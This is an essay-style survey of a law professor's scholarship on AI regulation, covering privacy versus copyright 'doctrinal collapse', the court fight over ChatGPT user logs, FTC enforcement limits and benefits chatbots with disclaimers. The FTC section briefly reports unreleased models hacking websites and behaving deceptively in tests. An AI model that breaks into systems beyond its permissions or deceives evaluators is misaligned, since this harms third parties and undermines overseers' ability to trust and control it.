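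Illinois's biometric privacy law applies more directly to Clearview because it requires companies to get consent before collecting faceprints, even from people they have no other dealings with. In 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit under that law by agreeing not to offer its database to most private companies anywhere in the US. Evidently, consent requirements can still restrain data processors when the law specifies which data is sensitive and people can sue. They would protect the shopper much less, because nobody could list in advance every purchase that might reveal a pregnancy.

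Ohm also noted that the article left for later work the difficult question of how a rule can distinguish harmful inferences from those that science depends on. Aggarwal (2024), who wasn't replying to Solow-Niederman, suggests focusing on harmful uses of data instead of on processing and inferences as such. Under that approach, a hospital could use shopping records to spot a disease early, but an employer couldn't use them to avoid hiring pregnant women. However, a rejected applicant may never find out why she was rejected, so some control over who can build such systems would still be useful, even with good rules on use.

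The FTC's notice cited the article about seven weeks before the journal published it. According to Solow-Niederman's CV, witnesses also cited it for two Senate hearings, one on AI legislation and the other on privacy and AI.

### Users and computing power

Her 2026 essay *The Supply Chain is a Circle* moves the focus to what happens after an AI system is released. Writers on AI governance often describe a supply chain that runs from data and models to a finished product. Solow-Niederman warns that this approach "risks overlooking what happens when people use AI tools", in a passage quoted on TeachPrivacy, the blog of her GW colleague Daniel Solove. She prefers a circle because people's use of a system feeds back into it.

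The essay separates privacy problems that arise in, out of and via generative AI, and argues that each kind needs a different policy. Roughly, a patient might type a diagnosis into a chatbot, the chatbot might reveal private facts about somebody else, or a stalker might use it to find a victim. Data rules could help with the first two. The stalker could do harm even with a system trained only on properly obtained data, so the essay goes beyond her 2020 focus on inputs. It also keeps that focus, because what users type can become data for the next version.

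Solow-Niederman presented *Compute and Control* at a symposium on AI and the administrative state in June 2026, and it is due out in 2027. The title recalls her earlier suggestion about mergers and processing power. Compute might be easier to regulate than data, since a company can copy a dataset almost for free but has to buy or rent its chips. It is too early to tell whether she will treat control of compute as an addition to data governance or as an alternative.

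## Studies of court cases, enforcement and contracts

In *AI and doctrinal collapse*, which the *Stanford Law Review* published in May 2026, Solow-Niederman used lawsuits, licensing deals and terms of service to examine how AI companies deal with American copyright law and information privacy law. Both fields already apply to the data that she wants regulators to watch more closely. She argues that the boundary between them is breaking down, which mostly benefits companies that are already powerful.

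### Two laws for the same data

Solow-Niederman describes US copyright law as mainly a system of incentives. Authors get rights they can sell, which gives them a reason to write and publishers a reason to pay them. Information privacy law, in her description, is mainly about control. It relies heavily on notice and choice, and does little to protect information that a person has already made public. She admits that both descriptions are simplified, and says that they cover current law rather than what the law should be.

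Suppose a nurse writes a blog post about her miscarriage and an AI company copies it to train a chatbot. Copyright applies because she wrote the post, and privacy law, which is meant to give people control over their information, should apply too because the post contains sensitive information about her health. The company replies that the post was public. This can form part of a fair use defence in copyright law, which allows some copying without permission, and it is nearly decisive in privacy law. If somebody then asks to see the training data, the company can refuse by saying its dataset is confidential. OpenAI has defended training on "publicly available" material as fair use, and in a lawsuit brought by authors it also resisted handing over a training dataset that it called "proprietary".

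Solow-Niederman calls the legal conditions that make this possible "doctrinal collapse." Both fields must apply to the same thing, the boundary between them must blur, and their purposes must be irreconcilable. The last condition is the hardest to accept, because a company that asked the nurse for permission could satisfy both laws. Their purposes therefore differ but don't always conflict.

Companies have long practiced what lawyers call regulatory arbitrage, which means leaving one set of rules for a more lenient one. A company might move its headquarters to a state with lower taxes, or call its drivers contractors to avoid employment law. The company that copied the nurse's post hasn't left either field of law, because both still cover the post. Arbitrage is something a company does, while collapse is a state of the law that a company can exploit. A regulatory gap differs from both because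 it involves too little law, not too much.

### Buying data and asking for it

Copyright claims currently cost AI companies much more than privacy claims. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by book authors. Early privacy suits over scraping failed. A judge dismissed a complaint of more than 200 pages against OpenAI, and the plaintiffs gave up. In a similar case against Google's parent company, the plaintiffs dropped their privacy claims and kept one copyright claim. Copyright has also provoked more public anger. OpenAI changed its approach in 2025 after rights holders protested that they had to opt out of its Sora 2 video generator, while scraping personal data has caused AI companies much less trouble.

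AI companies can reduce the copyright risk by buying data from another company. In 2024 Google and OpenAI each made a deal to license posts from Reddit, which has forums for people with chronic illnesses and people struggling with infertility. A teenager who described a new diagnosis there chose to post in public, under terms that let Reddit share what she wrote. But she probably didn't expect an AI company to train on it, and she had no part in the deal. By contrast, when HarperCollins licensed books to an AI company, it asked authors to opt in and paid them.

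The other way is to "ask" users for consent, usually through terms that few of them read. In April 2025 Meta told owners of its Ray-Ban smart glasses by email that they could no longer opt out of having their voice recordings stored in the cloud and would have to delete the recordings themselves. Under its privacy notice, Meta can keep recordings and transcripts for up to a year to improve its products, and an owner who objects can only stop using the product.

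Wealthy companies can more easily buy data to train AI, while companies with many users can more easily ask for it. Solow-Niederman compares Meta, which has more than 3 billion users, with Nvidia, which is very valuable but mostly sells chips to other businesses and so has fewer people to ask. A start-up may have neither money nor users. Ordinary people also lose out. An amateur musician, for example, has little leverage over a platform that trains on her songs. Organised groups can do better, as when Adobe and SoundCloud revised their terms after creators protested.

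Who benefits also depends on the courts. If judges decide that training on public material is fair use, companies will have less need to buy it, which would help start-ups and hurt publishers. But Meta would keep its advantage, because rivals still couldn't get its users' private data.

### The dispute over ChatGPT's logs

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, and other news organisations and authors also sued. The newspaper claimed that both ChatGPT's training and its answers infringed copyright. The news organisations therefore wanted OpenAI to keep and hand over its output logs, the records of ChatGPT's conversations with users. In May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, ordered the company to preserve the logs. OpenAI, which had already warned of conflicts with privacy laws around the world, objected that this would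 disregard its users' privacy.

The two sides then fought over a random sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample excluded business and education customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). OpenAI offered to search for conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work and produce only those. On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. She refused to reconsider in December. She said OpenAI hadn't shown how its users would be at risk when those details would be removed and the case had a protective order, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025).

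Solow-Niederman finalised her article that month. On 5 January 2026 the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld Wang's orders and rejected both the narrower search and the privacy objection, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Stein wrote that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the logs' relevance, as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). A commentary in the National Law Review (2026) called the ruling a significant victory for the plaintiffs.

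In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs that predate its filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the news organisations asked for sanctions. They accused OpenAI of deleting logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They also said that an OpenAI employee's testimony contradicted the company's earlier claims, according to O'Brien and Noveck's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026).

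OpenAI has since used the logs in its own defence. In a brief filed on 23 October 2026, it said its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is 1.2 per million conversations. The figure is more useful because the plaintiffs' experts could examine the full sample, which they couldn't have done if OpenAI had won in January. But it excludes close paraphrases, and the rate may have been higher before the filter.

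The Trump administration sided with OpenAI over training in September (AFP, *US government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit*, 2026). In early November, publishers claiming rights to 10.8 million works were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which would decide issues without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

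Solow-Niederman treats the dispute as strategic switching, in which AI companies said little about privacy while they were scraping the web, then made it a leading argument when somebody wanted their records. But the two positions concern different data, and a company can consistently believe that public web pages are free to use and that its users' chats should stay private. A better example of switching is OpenAI's training data, which the company has called public when defending the copying and confidential when resisting disclosure. Even that isn't necessarily a contradiction, because a company can legitimately keep secret which public pages it chose and how it prepared them.

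The court also needed no new doctrine to weigh users' privacy against the need for evidence, and it gave the news organisations the logs with some protection for users. Solow-Niederman anticipated this objection, arguing that switching does damage even when judges reject it, because the public can't predict which rules will apply. Months of uncertainty do harm, but less than the word "collapse" suggests.

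### Remedies and objections

Her most concrete remedy draws on conflict of laws, the rules courts use when the laws of two states or countries could govern the same dispute. She would adapt the idea to disputes that two fields of law could govern. Judges would apply an "anti-switching" presumption, under which a party couldn't make incompatible claims at different points in a lawsuit without a compelling reason.

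Judges could also ask which field's purpose fits the facts better. Solow-Niederman points to a 2024 case in which X sued Bright Data, which had scraped its site. The judge held that federal copyright law overrode X's state-law claims, but added that it shouldn't override similar claims brought to protect users' privacy. She acknowledges that judges who weigh purposes this way could end up making policy.

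The law professor Stacy-Ann Elvy, who reviewed the article in Jotwell in February 2026, called it an "impressive contribution" and found its central argument convincing. Her review is wholly favourable, and she doesn't consider whether companies are just doing what litigants have always done. American court rules let a defendant argue that it never copied a book and that, if it did, the copying was fair. Courts can also use judicial estoppel to stop a party that won with one position from later taking the opposite one. The anti-switching presumption would go further, because it would also cover positions that hadn't yet succeeded in court. Solow-Niederman concedes that switching may be "just good lawyering", but thinks that letting companies choose between fields with different purposes does too much harm to the legal system.

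Solow-Niederman's presumption works poorly in the dispute over the logs, because the privacy at stake was that of ChatGPT's users, not OpenAI's. If Wang had disregarded their privacy because OpenAI was being inconsistent, the users would have suffered for the company's behaviour. Wang could have treated their privacy as a compelling reason to hear the argument, but then the presumption would have made no difference.

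Overlapping laws can also protect people better than a single law. If a man posts his former partner's intimate selfie online, privacy law may not get it removed quickly. But she took the picture, so she normally owns the copyright and can demand that the website take it down. Solow-Niederman replies that using one field of law to repair harms in another works only if the two remain distinct. She also accepts that blurring the line between fields can be useful, citing the FTC's use of consumer protection law in privacy cases.

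Two laws protect people best when a company has to obey both. For the Reddit posts, a licence dealt with copyright, and privacy law required almost nothing more. This suggests that weak privacy law is the main problem and that the overlap between copyright and privacy law matters less. Solow-Niederman partly agrees, since she also recommends stronger federal privacy protection. European law already requires a legal basis for each stage of processing personal data, which raises the cost of collecting it. But AI developers there have generally relied on contracts or their own "legitimate interests", so a stricter law doesn't always give people a real choice.

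Her last source of remedies is legal pluralism, the study of places where more than one legal system operates at once, such as a community with both religious and state courts. She wants institutions that can serve the purposes of both privacy and copyright law without letting one displace the other. This is the least developed part of the article, as she offers the anti-switching presumption as an example and leaves most of the design of these institutions to later work.

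### Data breaches and AI lawsuits

Solow-Niederman wrote about using lawsuits to protect privacy before she began publishing on AI. Her student essay, *Beyond the Privacy Torts* (2018), called for reviving a common law approach to data breaches, in which judges develop the law case by case. The traditional privacy torts let people sue over conduct such as spying on them or publicising private facts. They fit data breaches badly because the company that lost the data has usually just been careless, and the thief is hard to find.

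Victims also struggle to prove harm. A person whose Social Security number has been stolen may wait years before anybody misuses it, and federal courts require a concrete injury. The Supreme Court made these cases harder in 2021, when it held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* that a risk of future harm isn't enough on its own to sue for damages. New common law claims could give judges a better account of what the company did wrong, but victims would still have to show a concrete injury in federal court.

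In *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* (2024), she treated lawsuits over AI as a form of regulation. They can require judges to examine precise facts, and an injured person can sue without waiting for Congress or an agency to act. But a judge may write a poor rule. Her title echoes an article by the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who argued that the case in front of judges can mislead them about what other cases will be like. She also worried that private litigation would be an inadequate form of public deliberation. Anthropic's settlement with book authors illustrates the problem, because it promised them money but ended the case before an appeals court could settle the law for everyone else.

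### What limits the FTC

An agency can act without waiting for a victim to sue. Congress has given the FTC power over "unfair or deceptive" practices in most of the economy. Roughly, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

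In *The Overton Window and Privacy Enforcement* (2023), Solow-Niederman argued that the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection power is flexible enough to deal with new technologies, and that its main limits are social, institutional and political. The Overton window is the range of policies that the public will accept at a given time. She applied the idea to enforcement, where the statute permits many cases but an agency with few staff or little political support will bring only some of them.

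The FTC's 2026 investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI fits her argument well. The agency is using its old consumer-protection power, but the politics changed after a series of incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. The investigation began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, and Walker (2026) reported on it on 30 September in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*.

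On 14 October the agency sent the companies demands of more than 50 pages each. It wanted documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*. Curi described the investigation as one of several steps by the Trump administration to show that it is being firm with AI companies. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the president's AI task force.

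The investigation doesn't yet show that the FTC has enough legal power. If a company told customers that its models were securely contained when it knew they weren't, the agency would have a fairly ordinary deception case. Consumer protection law would be harder to apply if a model broke into a stranger's website, especially if the company had made no promises to the owner. The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first violation of its basic ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* made it harder for the agency to recover money for consumers. Political support can help the FTC open an investigation, but it can't remove these limits and may not last until the case ends.

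### A benefits chatbot with a disclaimer

Solow-Niederman's essay *Clickwrap Accountability* is about government agencies that ask people to accept the risk of using a chatbot. Suppose Maria asks a chatbot on her state's website whether she qualifies for food assistance. It wrongly tells her that her income is too high, so she doesn't apply. If an official had rejected her application, she would normally have been entitled to written notice and a chance to appeal. But because no official made a decision, she has nothing to appeal.

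Maria could argue that the government should be held to what its chatbot told her. This argument, called equitable estoppel, rarely works against the government. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a former Navy welder had lost six months of disability benefits after receiving wrong advice about how much he could earn. The Supreme Court held that the advice couldn't entitle him to money that Congress hadn't authorised. Maria's case is more sympathetic because she did qualify, but her failure to apply would still be an obstacle.

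That leaves a disclaimer warning that the chatbot can make mistakes and that users should check its answers. Solow-Niederman calls this "clickwrap accountability" because agencies take the device from contract law and use it to make users responsible for the tool's performance. She thinks bringing it into public law is a mistake when notice and choice has already worked so badly for privacy. Unlike an ordinary customer, Maria can't switch to another food assistance programme.

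Leaflets and telephone helplines give wrong answers too, but Solow-Niederman argues that people rely more on chatbots than on earlier automated guidance. This is plausible because a reply about a person's own income can sound like a decision. The chatbot may still help more people apply than it discourages, but this would be hard to check because people who give up after a wrong answer leave no application behind.

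Solow-Niederman presented the essay at a Fordham symposium in February 2026, and her CV lists it as forthcoming in the *Fordham Law Review*. In the abstract she calls for better public law protections but doesn't specify any. One modest protection would be for agencies to save chatbot conversations and accept late applications from people whom a chatbot wrongly turned away.
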